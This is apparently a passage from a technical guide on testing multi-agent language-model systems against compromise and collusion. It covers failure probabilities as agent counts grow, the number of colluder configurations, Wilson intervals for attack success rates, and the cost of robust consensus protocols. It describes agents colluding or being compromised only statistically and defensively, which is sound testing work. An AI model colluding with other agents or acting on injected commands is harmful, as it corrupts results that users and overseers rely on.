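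Yang and colleagues recommend changing one feature of a system at a time and checking whether an effect persists when the agents don't interact. Sometimes a calculation can do part of this check. In *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which agents can run commands on a computer. When any one agent could trigger an action, the probability of compromise was 0.24 with one agent and 0.86 with seven. Seven independent agents would give 1 − 0.76⁷, or 0.85, so the larger number of agents is enough to explain the increase. If four of the seven had to agree, the probability would be about 0.06 for independent agents but still 0.24 for agents that were always compromised together.

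Varying who colludes can take many tests, because there are 385 ways to choose between one and four colluders from ten agents. If agents on the same model are interchangeable, ten agents split five, three and two across three models give only 29 distinct cases. Random variation will make some of these cases look worse than they are. Suppose nine cases all have a true failure rate of 10% and each gets 20 runs. There is a 72% chance that at least one will show a rate of 20% or more, so the case that looks worst needs a second test on new questions.

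Failed attacks never rule out a stronger one, so the result should come with a description of how hard the testers searched.

### How many runs are enough

Language models give varying outputs, and replayed attacks in the competition often failed on the same model they had beaten before. A test therefore estimates a failure rate. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. If a share p of n runs fail, its limits are

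(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If all the runs have the same outcome, the formula becomes much simpler. When an attack succeeds every time, the lower limit on its success rate is n/(n + 3.84). When it never succeeds, the upper limit is 3.84/(n + 3.84).

| Runs | If every attack succeeds, the true rate is at least | If no attack succeeds, the true rate is at most |
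|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72% | 28% |
| 25 | 87% | 13% |
| 100 | 96% | 4% |
| 400 | 99% | 1% |

Ten runs can be enough to show an effect as large as that of Anand and Pappas's filter, because the intervals for none in ten and ten in ten are far apart. Detecting small differences requires many more runs. A tester needs about 200 at each number of colluders to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 10% from one of 20%.

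The formula assumes independent runs. Suppose 25 runs consist of five questions asked five times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between repeats of a question. They are then worth about eight independent runs, and zero failures are consistent with a failure rate of up to 32%. The same problem affects the competition results. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% for agents that use tools, with an interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval looks too narrow, because a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results and many attempts reused the same idea.

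### What extra agents cost

Testing the ten agents in the example with zero to four colluders gives 30 cases, including the one with no attacker. At 100 runs each, a plain vote takes 30,000 calls to a language model. Self-Anchored Consensus, at 130 calls per question over six rounds, takes 390,000. Searching for attacks adds calls to both totals.

In everyday use, each additional agent adds one call per question in a plain vote, 1 + T calls in a debate with T rounds of revision, and 1 + 2T calls under Self-Anchored Consensus. The amount of text grows faster than the number of calls. If every agent reads every other agent's answer, ten agents read 90 answers per round and twenty read 380.

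If a trusted aggregator takes the median and the group already has as many colluders as the median can tolerate, tolerating one more requires two more agents, which adds two calls if each agent answers once. Self-Anchored Consensus also needs about two more agents in a fully connected group, but those two agents make 26 calls per question over six rounds. Exact agreement without signatures needs three more agents for each additional colluder.

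These figures hold only if the new agents fail independently of the old ones. An eleventh agent on model A costs about as much to run as one on a new model of similar size, but leaves the group just as exposed to a flaw in A. Putting it on a fourth model instead would let the group reach agreement without signatures even if all five agents on A were corrupt.
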